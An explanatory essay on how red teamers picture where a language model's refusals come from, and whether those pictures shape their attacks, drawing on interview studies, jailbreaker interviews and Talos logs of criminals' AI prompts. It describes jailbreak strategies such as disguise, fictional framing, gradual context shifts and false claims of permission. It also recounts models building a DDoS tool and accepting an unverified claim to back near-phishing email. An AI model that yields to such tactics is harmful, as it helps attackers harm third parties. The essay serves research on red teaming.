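# How Red Teamers' Beliefs About Where a Model's Safety Lives Shape Their Attacks

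## What does it mean to ask where a model's safety lives?

A large language model is a program that has learned from an enormous amount of text to predict what text comes next. ChatGPT and Claude run on these models, and both refuse some requests, such as those for instructions for making a weapon or help with fraud. A red teamer looks for a model's weaknesses by trying to make it misbehave, either as a job or as a hobby. A jailbreak is an input that gets a model to do what its training or safeguards should prevent.

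A red teamer needs some idea of what produces a model's refusals before deciding what to type next. Some people picture a guard in front of a model that would otherwise answer anything. Others think training has changed the whole model, so that refusing is part of how it behaves. Either picture could be wrong, and attackers might try the same things whatever they believe.

Pictures like these are folk theories. Lin (2026), in *Six misconceptions about large language models*, uses the term for informal explanations, often partial and unspoken, that people use to make sense of a technology and to guide what they do with it. The term describes the explanation and isn't an insult to the person who holds it, since a researcher can hold a technical account and a folk theory of the same system at once. People also switch between theories. *If You're Not Doing It, Somebody Else Is* (2026) describes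 how long-term chatbot users treat the system sometimes as a tool and sometimes as something like a person, depending on the risk they face at the time. So a red teamer may well hold both pictures and switch between them, even within an hour.

### How a chat model comes to refuse

A model reads and writes tokens, which are short chunks of text, often a word or part of one. Given the tokens so far, it computes a probability for every possible next token, picks one, adds it to the text and starts again. In symbols, it computes

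p(next token | x, θ)

where x is the text so far and θ stands for the model's weights. The weights are the strengths of the connections between the network's units, typically billions of numbers. Training sets them, and they stay fixed while people use the model. The units sit in layers, each of which passes its results on to the next. Activations are the numbers that the layers compute while processing a particular text. The weights are therefore the same in every conversation, and the activations change with every token.

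(A "layer" in this sense is a stage of computation. People who speak of a "safety layer" usually mean something else, a coating over the model, and the shared word probably does the coating picture some favors.)

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes how developers build such a model in stages. They first pre-train the network on billions or trillions of examples over weeks or months, which produces a "base model" with broad knowledge but no dependable habit of refusing. Post-training then adapts the base model for use. Developers train it on sample answers or reward the outputs that human raters prefer. They also write attacks and train the model to decline them. Refusal training is the part of post-training that teaches the model to turn down harmful requests. It changes θ so that the tokens that open a refusal become more probable after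 a harmful request. It adjusts the same weights that hold the model's knowledge and skills, as Lin stresses, and adds no new part to the network.

When a company turns the model into a product, it usually writes a system prompt, a block of instructions that the model receives before the user's first message. It may also run safeguard classifiers, separate programs that screen text before the model receives it or after the model produces it. In the formula, refusal training changes θ, a system prompt changes x, and a classifier changes neither.

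Real products show the difference. *Claude's new constitution* (Willison, 2026) recounts how Richard Weiss got Claude Opus 4.5 to reproduce a document about its own values that was not in its system prompt. Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, confirmed that it had used the document in training, which means the text had changed θ. It later published the full text, which runs to more than 35,000 tokens, over ten times the length of the published system prompt. Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which Anthropic launched in June 2026, are the opposite case. They share one underlying model, but the Mythos version has some of the safeguards lifted. Two products with the same weights can thus differ in what they will answer.

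### What an attacker can see

A refusal looks much the same whichever mechanism produced it. An attacker's level of access determines how far they can trace the refusal to its source. Of the many levels of access, three matter most here.

| Access | What the attacker observes | What the attacker can change | What stays hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat window | Replies, and any notices the product displays | Their own messages | The network's internals and, as a rule, the system prompt and classifiers |
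| Programming interface (API), for sending requests from one's own code | Replies in bulk; with some models, the probability of each token | Messages, often the system prompt, some settings; with some models, further training on the company's servers | Usually the weights, activations and classifiers |
| Downloaded weights | Everything the network computes, including its activations | The weights themselves | Any classifier that runs only on the company's servers |

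Developers can give evaluators access that the public does not get. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie et al., 2026) sorts this access into black-box (send queries, read outputs), grey-box (a limited view of the internals, or of the classifiers' responses) and white-box (full view, with the power to alter the model). Even with black-box access, an evaluator can ask the same question with and without a safeguard and see what changes, if the developer lets them switch the classifiers off or supplies a version of the model without harmlessness training. An ordinary user can't make this comparison and has to guess what each safeguard does.

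Anyone can download the weights of an open-weight model, which removes much of the guesswork about the network, but the download doesn't include the whole product. Lin's example is DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model that avoids certain political subjects. In the official app, filters on the company's servers monitor the conversation and sometimes interrupt or overwrite an answer. Running the downloaded weights at home removes those filters, but the model still refuses some questions because post-training put some of the avoidance into the weights. Lin writes that outsiders can't see the boundary between weights and filters in a closed model.

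### Two views and the three questions inside them

The filter view holds that safety is a separate, removable layer over a model that would otherwise comply. There are good reasons to hold it. Separate filters exist, and companies add and remove them. A base model acquires most of its abilities before anyone trains it to refuse. And when a model refuses a request but answers a reworded version, it feels much like getting past a filter that checks only for certain words.

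According to the built-in view, safety is part of the model's trained character and spreads through its weights. One argument for this view is that refusal training and everything else the model learns end up in the same weights, θ. The view also matches what at least one developer is trying to achieve. Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues (2026) write in *Claude's Constitution*, an earlier version of which Weiss had found, that Anthropic generally prefers cultivating values and judgment to imposing strict rules, partly because teaching even a narrow behavior often has broad effects on the model's understanding of what it is. Experiments outside Anthropic also suggest that narrow training can have broad effects. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2025), in *International AI Safety Report 2025*, describe models that gave malicious advice on unrelated subjects after researchers trained them further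 to write insecure computer code. Still, a developer's intention is weak evidence about the result, and Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues acknowledge that Claude may not always live up to the constitution.

Lin counts the filter view, as applied to post-training, among his six misconceptions, and on the mechanics he is right. But the two views disagree about more than mechanics. Each one bundles together answers to three questions that have little to do with one another:

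- Is safety a separate component, or part of the model?
- If it is part of the model, is it concentrated in a small portion of the network or spread throughout?
- Is it easy or hard to remove?

In the filter view, safety is separate from the model, located in one place, and easy to defeat, while in the built-in view it is part of the model, spread throughout it, and hard to defeat. People infer one of these properties from another, although none of them implies the others.

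Where something is located doesn't determine how hard it is to remove. Cheap dye reaches every thread of a white shirt, yet one wash takes it out. A knot in a plank sits in one spot, but cutting it out leaves a hole. A classifier on a company's own server is a separate program from the model, yet a person typing into a chat window can't switch it off.

A safety measure trained into a model's weights is not necessarily permanent. "Unlearning", for example, is training meant to suppress dangerous knowledge. It changes the weights themselves rather than adding a separate component, yet the 2025 report by Bengio and colleagues cites research in which further training on fewer than 100 examples reversed it. Unlearning is not refusal training, so this doesn't settle how durable refusals are.

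Safety stored in a model's weights can be unevenly spread among them. *Localizing Safety Alignment* (Zong, Mohanty and Krishnamachari, 2026) copied selected groups of weights from safety-trained models into matching models without that training, then counted how many refusals transferred. Copying feed-forward weights, which process each token's information separately, transferred at least 2.7 times as many refusals as copying attention weights, which let the network draw on other tokens in the text. The imbalance is less dramatic than it sounds, because feed-forward weights make up most of such a network.

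DeepSeek-R1's avoidance of political topics comes partly from the app's filters, which are separate from the model, and partly from the model's training. Independent groups have greatly reduced the trained-in part through further training or by editing weights, and they report that the model largely kept its reasoning ability. Lin concludes that the censorship is neither a detachable mask nor an unchangeable essence, which means both folk theories are partly wrong about it.

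The word "remove" is also ambiguous. A jailbreak leaves the weights unchanged, so the next user gets the same refusals. Editing the weights changes the model for everyone who uses that copy. A safeguard might be easy to bypass but hard to edit out of the weights, or the reverse, and "the safety came off easily" could describe either kind of removal.

### What each view leads one to expect

If a separate checker does the refusing, the attacker has to get a request past it. Disguise is the natural method, since the request only has to look harmless to the checker while staying intelligible to the model behind it. Once the request gets through, the model should answer it as well as it answers requests on any other subject. Removing the checker should not make the model less capable, and someone with access to the whole product should be able to identify which part is the checker.

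On the built-in view, by contrast, disguising a request should tend to fail, because a network that can interpret the request well enough to answer it can also do so well enough to decline. An attacker would do better to change the context (who is asking, for what purpose, in what role), so that the same trained disposition leads to a different reply. Removing the refusals should take extensive retraining and disturb other behavior.

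Some of these expectations make poor tests. A successful disguise, for example, is weak evidence about whether a separate component exists. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes findings that chatbots are more likely to take harmful actions when people use languages that are scarce in the training data. A filter that handled only English well would produce that pattern, but so would refusal training with mostly English examples, in which case the gap would be in the weights. The side effects of removal are better evidence, as is the comparison Lin recommends, which holds the external filters fixed and checks which behaviors change with and without the post-training.

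### Behavior is well measured, beliefs hardly at all

Researchers usually report the strength of an attack as an attack success rate, the share of harmful requests that a model answers under that attack. A stated judge, either a person or another model, scores the responses. Many such figures are available. One crowdsourced project that both *International AI Safety Report* documents cite gathered more than 60,000 successful attacks.

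The same model could look sturdy or flimsy depending on whether a paper reports the attack success rate for one attempt or for several. Developers reported in 2025 that attackers with ten attempts succeeded about half the time at prompt injection, a family of attacks that uses crafted inputs to get around safeguards. If the attempts were independent, a success rate of 7 percent per attempt would produce that result, since 1 − 0.93^10 is roughly 0.5. *EvalSafetyGap* (Ulurmak and Kurban, 2026), a survey of 373 studies, finds that jailbreak success depends on the assumed attacker, the number of attempts, the judge and the defenses in place. The survey also covers the idea that safety training changes a model's outputs but leaves its internal representations partly intact, which it classes as a hypothesis tied to particular models and experiments.

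There is far less evidence about what attackers believe. *Summon a Demon and Bind It* (Inie, Stray and Derczynski, 2023), the main interview study, is based on 28 interviews from December 2022 and January 2023 and was designed to study motives and techniques. Lin calls the filter view common but doesn't count how many people hold it. It was also the only one of his six misconceptions for which he found no explicit example in publishers' AI policies.

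No published study appears to measure red teamers' beliefs first and then compare their attacks, so the evidence for a link is indirect. It is also hard to interpret, because red teamers' access to the model affects which attacks they use. *Red-Teaming for Generative AI* (Feffer, Sinha and colleagues, 2024) reviewed six red-teaming exercises and found that crowdsourced teams worked only through programming interfaces and under time limits, while subject experts had looser limits and sometimes received versions without guardrails. Whatever they believe about where safety lives, red teamers with only a text box will write prompts, while those with the weights can edit them.

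## How do red teamers picture a model's safety?

The fullest evidence comes from the weeks after ChatGPT's release, when people were posting jailbreaks online and had not yet agreed on a name for what they were doing. Inie and colleagues approached the most active participants in those discussions, then asked each interviewee to suggest others. They interviewed 28 people, including professors, a penetration tester (someone companies pay to break into their systems), an artist and someone who did inventory at a weed farm. Nearly all were men. The researchers also approached twelve practitioners who weren't men, but only four agreed to talk.

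The study uses grounded theory, so the researchers built an explanation from the interviews instead of starting with a hypothesis. They asked open questions, explained their aims only afterwards, and invited people to share a screen and attack a model live. They marked more than 2,000 passages in about 27 hours of video with 265 different tags, then grouped the tags into 16 categories. They stopped recruiting when new interviews no longer added much. One interviewee joined the team partway through to help with the analysis, and the acknowledgements list a co-author, Jonathan Stray, among the participants. Inie and colleagues published the study in *PLOS One* in January 2025, two years after the interviews.

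The study doesn't report how many of the 28 red teamers believed in a filter, because the researchers mostly chose not to count opinions. They argue that nobody can meaningfully measure how many people "thought" something, or how strongly, and that when the aim is to discover what people do, a practice with a single practitioner still counts. So they write "most" for more than 14 people, "many" or "several" for 7 to 13, "some" for 4 to 6 and "few" for two or three. This is a sensible way to map a new activity, but it means the study can establish that a picture of safety existed among attackers but not how common it was.

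### Walls, nets and cake

The interviews weren't about where a model's safety sits. The closest evidence is a table of the metaphors interviewees used for attacking models. The phrases are the interviewees' own, but the authors chose the headings. "Fortress", for example, is the authors' label for remarks about walls, guards and nets. The last column in the version below is an inference from the phrases, not a finding of the study.

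| Model as | Interviewees' words | What the words suggest about refusals |
|---|---|---|
| Fortress | "getting around the walls", "bypassing the guard" | A barrier stands between the attacker and the answer |
| Object in space | "pushing it into a corner" | They depend on where the conversation has moved the model |
| Vehicle | "steering the model" | They depend on direction, and the attacker can take the wheel |
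| Landscape | "get stuck in the local maxima" | Some regions produce them and others don't |
| Material | "let's try to bend it" | They are a property of the whole thing, like stiffness |
| Deity | "invoking GPT-3" | Very little |
| Cake | "morality has been baked into this thing" | They run all the way through |
| Captive or servant | "difficult to get it to break out" | Something holds back a model that would act otherwise |

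Fortress talk was the most frequent, followed by talk of the model as an object that one can push around. This doesn't show that most red teamers held the filter view. The fortress examples in the table come from only seven people, and some, such as "explore its limit", barely suggest a wall. People in computer security also said "bypass" and "backdoor" long before anyone attacked a chatbot, and a person can use those words without having any view about the mechanism.

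The cake metaphor is more revealing, although only two people are quoted using it. One began by describing "this ethics layer that they put on top of it", then corrected himself mid-sentence, saying it was not necessarily on top but "baked into it". He had moved from the filter view towards the built-in view, though perhaps only halfway, since he was still describing a layer. The other person said that morality had been baked in but also spoke of getting to "the other side of the barrier", so at least one interviewee used both pictures.

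Participants differed much less on whether safety is easy to defeat. The authors report that no participant lacked confidence that red teaming would keep succeeding, and a professional red teamer struggled to remember a single failure. The confident participants must have included those who thought morality was baked into the model, so they evidently didn't infer that it would be hard to get around.

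These people were attacking GPT-3 and the first version of ChatGPT, and the study notes that many of their techniques no longer work on the most popular models. A metaphor that suited those systems may not suit a current product with several kinds of safeguard. The study also covered only prompts that people wrote by hand, so it leaves out anyone who edits a model's weights.

### What attackers thought they were exploiting

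The authors sorted the attacks that people described into 12 strategies, which contain 35 techniques and fall into five categories:

- **Language:** changing the form in which a request is written.
- **Rhetoric:** borrowing the moves that people use to persuade one another.
- **Possible worlds:** describing a setting where different ethics or physics apply.
- **Fictionalizing:** leaning on familiar genres, stories and characters.
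- **Stratagems:** tricks that often rely on some knowledge of how models compute.

The authors don't claim this list covers every possible attack, and they expected parts of it to go out of date before publication. The reasons people gave matter more here than the categories, because an attacker could choose the same fictional setting either to hide a request from a filter or to change how the whole network responds to it.

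One interviewee wanted to distract the model in order to "slip something through the filter". Another explained that the model "attaches to contexts", and that when the context shifts, "the algorithm is associating the situation with this other set of priorities". His explanation requires no filter, only a single network whose behavior varies with the situation in the text, as one would expect on the built-in view. Yet he concluded that "you just end up bypassing its net", an image that fits the other view. This mismatch is a good reason not to infer anyone's beliefs directly from the table of metaphors.

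A third person wrote prompts as if he were "writing directions for a human being" who is diligent and has perhaps a high-school education, but can't ask questions. In this picture, the model is a reader who may misunderstand, and there is no barrier to get past. But he was mostly describing how he gets good work out of a model, by correcting one fault in the output at a time, and he might have explained a refusal differently.

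Some interviewees thought the weakness was in the text. One pointed out that developers have no way to tell a model which part of its input is untrusted and which part to obey, and he called the resulting vulnerability "currently unfixable". Another described a security check written as a story in which a character monitored incoming prompts. He said the check was "nothing more than a narrative" to the model, so attackers could get rid of it by continuing the story. Both men were talking about restrictions in x, the earlier notation for the text the model receives. The two folk theories, which place safety in a separate program or a trained character, don't obviously account for such restrictions.

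A few attackers wrote the system prompt themselves, included a restriction, and then checked whether an attack broke it. This is the closest anyone in the study came to testing a picture of safety by experiment, but it tests only how firmly a model sticks to written instructions and doesn't isolate the effect of refusal training.

Some people picture safety as a rate, with no particular location. One interviewee described people who regenerate an answer 100 times, get 12 toxic replies and announce that "the model is 12% toxic". Researchers treat safety in roughly the same way when they report an attack success rate. This view includes no account of the mechanism that makes a model safe or unsafe.

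### Powders and potions

Some red teamers give up on rational explanations of why a model does what it does, and instead mix things together and see what happens. "Summon a Demon and Bind It" calls this the "alchemist mindset" and treats it as one of five defining features of red teaming, along with pushing at limits, lack of malice, manual work and team effort. The interviewee who was its main advocate enjoyed calling prompts spells and models demons, and the study's title comes from his comparison of opening prompts to a summoning. He disliked the word "toolbox" because people usually know what a tool does, and described what he had as more like a "pile of powders and potions".

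He said this mindset helps "to keep yourself honest" and stops people from believing their own hype about what the models can do. Holding no theory deserves to count as a third position, beside the filter view and the built-in view. A person without a theory can't be misled by a wrong one, and in the winter of 2022 an attacker with only a chat window didn't know what was producing the refusals.

The authors' claim that red teaming *requires* the mindset is less clearly true. Several interviewees reasoned in some detail about why their attacks worked, and the strategies often depend on technical knowledge. Refusing to theorize is also hard. The man who wrote for a diligent reader said that much of his skill lay in "snap judgments about what techniques will work", and such judgments rest on some expectation about how the model behaves, even if the person can't put it into words.

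Few of these people could easily have found out that they were wrong. Most kept no orderly record of their prompts or the replies, and developers kept changing the models, so an attack that worked one week might fail the next for reasons outsiders couldn't see. They also learned a lot from each other. One described the active community as "maybe at most like a dozen people on Twitter" who adopted and reworked each other's ideas, as in improvised theater. A way of talking about safety could spread through such a group whether or not it was accurate. The researchers also found interviewees partly by asking other interviewees, so the 28 accounts are not independent.

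Academic red teamers also work without a theory of where a model's safety lives, but they do so more systematically. For *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice*, Alvarado Garcia, Wan and colleagues (2026) interviewed 22 people who create or reuse collections of attack prompts. All had computer science backgrounds, and 15 were doctoral students. Twenty treated red teaming as a search through an enormous space of possible prompts, in which the job is to find where a model fails and avoid wasting effort on near-duplicates. The other two treated it as detecting bad content, such as hate speech or self-contradiction. Alvarado Garcia and colleagues trace the search framing to people's training in reinforcement learning (training by reward) and the detection framing to older work on classifying text.

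Red teamers can search for failures without knowing why the model refused other prompts, as long as they can recognize a failure when they find one. In this respect, the doctoral student measuring coverage is much like the alchemist, though the student also keeps track of the results.

### Pliny, John V and Joey Melo

Pliny the Liberator is a pseudonymous hacker known for jailbreaking one new model after another. On the Latent Space podcast episode *Jailbreaking AGI* (2025), he said that writing jailbreaks is "99% intuition" and spoke of forming "a bond" with a model. He seems to mean a feel for how the model will process an input, which he develops by probing it in different ways. He thinks technical knowledge helps "a little bit" with jailbreaks and matters more in other security work. He attacks models almost entirely through chat windows, so he has little besides intuition to go on.

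Pliny has a mixed picture of safety. He describes his aim as getting around "any guardrails, classifiers, system prompts" that stand in the way, and he complains that companies add "layers and layers" to their models. The word "layers" suggests filters over an intact model, but he applies it both to text classifiers, which are separate programs, and to training on human feedback, which changes the model's weights. He says the result of all these layers is "lobotomization", which suggests that training has cut something out of the model. If so, there is no intact, willing model underneath to liberate. Each image might be right about a different safeguard, but they can't both be right about the same one. As evidence of damage, he offered an impression, without figures, that less guarded models do better on benchmarks for their size.

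John V prefers what he calls soft jailbreaks, slow conversations that avoid "landmines or triggers". In this picture, safety consists of alarms at particular spots, with open ground between them. Both a classifier watching the conversation and refusal training that reacts to certain kinds of wording would fit. He also favors research into how networks work internally over "putting bubble wrap on everything", which suggests that he sees many current safeguards as external.

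Much of what the two men say is about policy, though it's easy to mistake for testimony about models. Pliny considers it "a waste of time" to connect guardrails with safety, because an experienced attacker will quickly switch to another model. Neither that argument nor his appeal to freedom of information depends on where a model's refusals come from. Latent Space advertises the episode as explaining why guardrails are "security theater", but it is a host who brings up the idea in the conversation.

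One of Pliny's recommendations does depend on a belief about models. When companies hire his group, it advises them to look for fixes in the surrounding system, such as closing the hole through which an AI agent might leak someone's credit card number, before trying to fix the model through training. He says efforts to make models safe from the inside don't work, and he thinks he has shown this "every single time". He has broken a lot of models, but he also told the hosts about a public jailbreaking challenge run by Anthropic in which he got through about four of eight levels before a fault in the interface began accepting his old answer for the rest. Anthropic reset him to the beginning, and he chose not to start again. The challenge suggests that some safeguards slow him down, though it doesn't directly test his claim about training, since the host associated it with Anthropic's classifiers.

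Joey Melo, a security researcher at CrowdStrike, is more optimistic about guardrails. SecurityWeek's *Hacker Conversations* reports that he won every level of one AI hacking competition and all 39 challenges in another. He uses the language of the fortress view when he describes throwing things at a model "to see what sticks and what gets deflected by the guardrails". But when he explains why an attack works, he says that he changes the context of a conversation, and he imagines the model reasoning that its old rules belonged to other circumstances and no longer apply. A filter that looks for forbidden words doesn't reason, so this part of his account fits the built-in view.

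Melo told SecurityWeek that jailbreaking has become much harder over two years. Simple commands once worked, but attackers now need elaborate manipulation of context. An interviewee in the study by Inie and colleagues had predicted something similar. He expected attacks that exploit real ambiguity about what is appropriate to outlast blunt orders to disregard instructions. This is only one forecast, but it could be tested, unlike most of the metaphors.

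Melo believes that disclosing jailbreaks helps developers harden their models and that AI will probably be more secure in two years than it is now. Pliny thinks attackers will keep the advantage as long as the attack surface keeps growing. They talk about models in similar ways but disagree about whether guardrails are worth building, so a red teamer's view of whether guardrails are worthwhile tells us little about what he thinks they are.

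Public figures like these aren't a representative sample of red teamers. They are well known because their attacks succeeded, and we hear less about what unsuccessful red teamers believed. Their accounts also aren't independent of one another. On the podcast, John V named Melo as a member of BT6, the hacker collective that he and Pliny belong to. One of the podcast's hosts, swyx, is among the interviewees whom Inie and colleagues thank by name.

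## Do those pictures change what attackers try?

If red teamers act on their pictures of safety, people with different pictures should attack the same model differently. The difference should be easiest to see after a refusal. Almost any first attempt fits more than one picture, but before trying again, a red teamer has to decide what went wrong.

The table below lists the attacks that each picture should lead attackers to try. These predictions are inferred from the pictures, and nobody has confirmed them by experiment.

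| Picture | First attempts | After a refusal | With the weights in hand |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filter view | Disguise the request | Disguise it differently, or look for a version of the model without the filter | Find the layer and remove it |
| Built-in view | Persuade the model, give it a character to play, or shift the context slowly | Keep the request and change the reasons or the situation around it | Retrain the model broadly |
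| No theory | Whatever comes to mind or worked last time | Try something unrelated | Make various changes and see what happens |

The red teamers quoted so far don't fit neatly into these rows. John V's talk of landmines suggests the filter view, but his slow conversations belong in the second row. Joey Melo and the man in the interviews by Inie and colleagues who spoke of a model's "net" also combine the language of barriers with changes of context. Counting a slow conversation as a way of sneaking past a filter would remove the mismatch, but the table's predictions would then fit almost anyone and be useless as a test.

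Inie and colleagues cite research suggesting that metaphors can covertly influence how people reason, which is a good reason to collect them. They didn't set out to test that idea on red teamers, and no known study has done so by recording beliefs first and attacks afterwards. The available evidence is about related questions.

### Folk theories in ordinary computer security

The best evidence that folk theories can steer behavior comes from home computer users. In *Folk Models of Home Computer Security*, Wash (2010) identified eight folk models among them, four about viruses and other malware and four about hackers. People used these models to decide which security software to install and which expert advice to follow, and to justify ignoring the rest. For example, someone who thinks hackers target only the rich has little reason to protect a cheap laptop. Wash argues that botnets, networks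 of hijacked computers that criminals use to attack third parties, are hard to eliminate partly because they exploit gaps in these models.

The word "justify" leaves open whether the theory causes the behavior. A person who can't be bothered with updates may come up with a theory afterwards as an excuse.

Wash and Rader (2015), in *Too Much Knowledge?*, later surveyed a large representative sample of American internet users about their beliefs and protective habits. People with weakly held beliefs about viruses and hackers were the least likely to say that they protected themselves. The survey can't show whether the beliefs or the habits came first, but it raises the possibility, which the table leaves out, that people without a firm theory do less. The self-described alchemists among red teamers don't do less, but they are enthusiasts who chose the activity, while most people treat computer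 security as a chore.

Wash and Rader argue in *Influencing Mental Models of Security* that a "wrong" mental model can produce good security decisions. By the same logic, a red teamer could be mistaken about what produces refusals and still choose attacks that work.

A home user who ignores advice may go years without finding out whether it mattered, but a red teamer finds out within seconds whether a prompt worked, although not why. This quick feedback should reduce a bad theory's influence on what the red teamer types next. It should help much less with decisions that take more time and resources to act on, such as whether to spend a month learning to edit a model's weights. If beliefs affect attacks at all, they seem most likely to affect those decisions.

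Bieringer, Grosse and colleagues (2022), in *Industrial practitioners' mental models of adversarial machine learning*, studied people who knew much more about the technology. They interviewed 15 practitioners at European start-ups, asking them to draw their own systems and then say where an attack might come from. Participants often failed to separate attacks on machine learning from ordinary break-ins. One began talking about evasion, which means altering an input so that a model misjudges it, but by the end of the sentence was talking about cryptographic keys. Another saw the word "backdoor" and thought of tampered software modules. In machine learning, the word means a pattern that an attacker plants during training so that it later triggers a chosen output.

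The second example suggests how a borrowed word can lead someone to look in the wrong place. "Bypass" and "layer" could mislead a red teamer with a security background in the same way.

Participants also tended to think about whole workflows, whereas academic researchers usually study one model in isolation. Six of the 15 described several uses of machine learning within a project, or several separate pipelines. People used to thinking this way would naturally look for safeguards around a model as well as inside it, and many commercial products have both.

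The practitioners' actions were a poor guide to their beliefs. Three of them used explainable models, which can make an attack harder, but only one did so for that purpose. Others kept humans in the loop for reasons unrelated to security. One participant had seen fraudsters exploit gaps in AI systems, and he thought they probably didn't know that adversarial machine learning existed. So it's risky to infer an attacker's theory from an attack. The practitioners were also defenders, and many of the systems they had in mind were nothing like a chatbot that refuses requests.

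### Ninety-two people with the same request

*Don't Listen To Me* (Yu et al., 2024), a jailbreaking study, comes closest to the missing experiment. The researchers recruited 92 people through social media and word of mouth and asked them to rate their own knowledge of jailbreaking from 1 to 10. The 46 who chose 5 or lower counted as novices and the other 46 as experts. Everyone tried to get GPT-3.5 to write a believable fake news story, with as many attempts as they liked. The researchers explained what a jailbreak was but showed no examples, so as not to plant ideas. Half of each group could also use ChatGPT to help write the prompts.

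The two groups started differently. Thirty-nine novices began by simply asking for the story, compared with 11 experts, and every direct request failed. Twenty-one novices then made only minor changes, and those failed too. Among the experts, 41 imitated jailbreaks that were already in circulation. (The paper gives this as 95.3 percent, but 41 out of 46 is 89.1 percent.)

Experts generally got more detailed answers and succeeded more often, while some novices failed at every attempt. But many novices succeeded, so expertise wasn't required. Help from ChatGPT made no significant difference (p = 0.1159, against a threshold of 0.1).

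An expert could skip the direct request just from knowing that it fails, without any opinion about why, so the different starting points may not come from different theories. Yu and colleagues attribute the difference to familiarity with ChatGPT's restrictions. Participants also rated their own knowledge, and few gave themselves 8 or above.

One result does partly fit the table, which predicts that a person without a theory should try many things. Novices who invented their own strategies produced more varied prompts than the experts did, perhaps because they had seen fewer examples, as Yu and colleagues suggest. But this variety was across the group, and the prediction is about the range of things one person tries. The group could just as well have contained many people with firm but different theories.

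Participants' beliefs came up only afterwards, in an open-ended survey. Thirty-three of the 92 participants were astonished that a seemingly secure model could produce harmful material, so they had presumably expected its safeguards to hold. Yu and colleagues don't report whether these people had attacked differently from the rest. Because everyone had seen how the model responded by then, the survey is a poor record of what they believed at the start.

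The survey produced one clear case of a belief leading to an attack. A participant proposed offering the model a choice between the target request and something much worse, on the theory that it would settle for the lesser of two evils. The attack depends on the model weighing harms against each other, which is a fairly pure form of the built-in view, and it would make no sense against a list of forbidden words. When the researchers tried it, the model refused both requests. They describe their test as limited, and one failure on GPT-3.5 is little evidence about the built-in view in general.

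Another suggestion was to move gradually from a harmless request to a harmful one. When the researchers tried this, it also failed, partway through. Participants had to put each query in a separate conversation, which helps explain why nobody tried it during the sessions. Because of this rule, John V could not have used his favorite method in this study, whatever he believed.

### What criminals typed

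Logs record attacks directly, whereas interviews rely on people's accounts of them. In August 2026, Cisco's threat intelligence group, Talos, published *keep going bro youve got this*, an analysis of a large set of prompt histories from computers running AI coding tools. The attackers had exposed the files online by mistake, according to Axios' *Hackers' AI chat logs reveal evolving tactics* (2026). Some of these people were hunting for software flaws to report or sell, and others were building tools for crime. Most weren't red teamers in the usual sense, because they wanted the model's help and had no particular interest in its weaknesses.

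Talos found that most of the time, an attacker simply said the work was allowed and the model complied. It found no sophisticated encoding or elaborate trickery. Claiming to own the targeted equipment was among the most common approaches, and many attackers said their work was part of a hacking competition or a bug bounty, in which companies pay people who report flaws. The analysis gives no counts for these tactics.

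Attackers who claim to have permission seem to be acting on the built-in view. They state the request openly and change the context they give for it, as one would to persuade a person. But the same logs also contain moves from the filter view's row. Some attackers split a suspicious job into harmless-looking parts, and one group built a platform around neutral wording. Another attacker, refused by one model, switched to an uncensored version, which complied.

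The responses to refusal are more informative, although Talos describes only a few. One man was building a tool for flooding websites with traffic, and he already seemed to control nearly 2,000 hijacked Android TVs. When the model began to object, he kept insisting that the machines were his own and the traffic was simulated. The model kept objecting, but by then it had already built the basic tool. He argued with the model, whereas the other attacker had replaced it, which is the kind of difference the table predicts. We can't tell from the logs whether the two men had different theories or just different options. Talos judged that the man with the TVs had little understanding of programming, so he may not have known how to do anything except argue.

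In another case, an operator was preparing to send bulk email to tens of millions of addresses. The model objected that many of the recipients had never signed up and called the plan close to phishing. He replied that they were former users of his own site. The model accepted this without evidence, reversed its judgment and supplied an excuse for the suspicious names of his mailing lists. It's unclear whether he thought of this as getting around a safeguard, since it may have felt to him like winning an argument with a contractor.

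These attackers were also careless enough to leave their chat histories in public. Someone with a more elaborate theory and more elaborate attacks might never appear in a collection like this.

### Access, goals, copying and habit

What attackers try can have simpler explanations than their beliefs, and the most basic is access. Axios reports that the attackers in the Talos logs mostly used closed models, whose weights they couldn't have edited even if they were sure that safety was a removable layer. Another such explanation is the rule about separate conversations in the study by Yu and colleagues.

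Attackers' goals also explain much of what they try. Permission is an obvious thing to claim when the task is hacking, because the same task is legal for a tester the owner has hired. Nick Biasini of Talos told Axios that models are "in a tough spot" because they have to support people who do vulnerability research or red teaming for a living. An attacker therefore only has to say what an honest customer would say, and doesn't need a theory of why models refuse. Someone asking for a fake news story has no equivalent permission to claim, and some novices in the jailbreaking study claimed a protective purpose instead.

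People in competitions don't choose their own goals. Inie and colleagues raise this concern about HackAPrompt, a global contest in which the aim was almost always to make a model print one fixed phrase. Its ten levels had different constraints, including input filters. Contestants who faced an actual filter had good reason to disguise their prompts, even if they firmly believed the built-in view.

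Copying may be the strongest rival explanation for what experienced attackers try. The experts in the jailbreaking study imitated known prompts so closely that they often reused the names of the fictional AI characters in them. When Yu and colleagues took a successful prompt apart, changing the characters' names weakened it less than any other change they tested. People were apparently copying details that mattered little along with the parts that worked. One interviewee in the study by Inie and colleagues stressed that most of the attacks in his well-known blog post were other people's. People in such a community can keep passing on an attack long after they have forgotten the theory behind it, if there ever was one.

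Academics also copy attacks. Ten of the 22 people Alvarado Garcia and colleagues interviewed reused existing collections of attack prompts. Some did so because little else was available at the time. Another chose a collection because earlier papers had used it, which allowed a fair comparison.

The case for habit rests largely on the same interviews. Both interviewees who treated red teaming as detecting bad content worked on conversations of several turns, compared with only one of the 20 who treated it as a search. This is the closest any of these studies comes to linking how people think about red teaming with which attacks they study. But the first group has only two people, and one of them defined red teaming as making a model contradict itself over a dialogue, which takes more than one turn. The groups also differ in what they think red teaming is for, and people in either group could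 have held any view about where safety lives.

Professional training explains less of the split than Alvarado Garcia and colleagues suggest. Fourteen of their interviewees described themselves as experts in language models or language processing, yet only two used the detection framing. The search framing supposedly comes from machine learning or reinforcement learning, but just four gave either as their background. So the 20 people who saw red teaming as a search probably didn't get that view mainly from their original specialty. They may have picked it up from the field they had joined, which would make it another case of copying.

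Red teamers can believe that a type of attack is important and still not use it. Alvarado Garcia and colleagues report that their interviewees stressed the importance of multi-turn attacks, but 19 of the 22 worked on single prompts, which are cheaper to run in bulk and easier to compare with earlier results. If researchers don't follow their own stated views about which attacks matter, a half-formed picture of a wall or a cake probably has even less influence on what they try.

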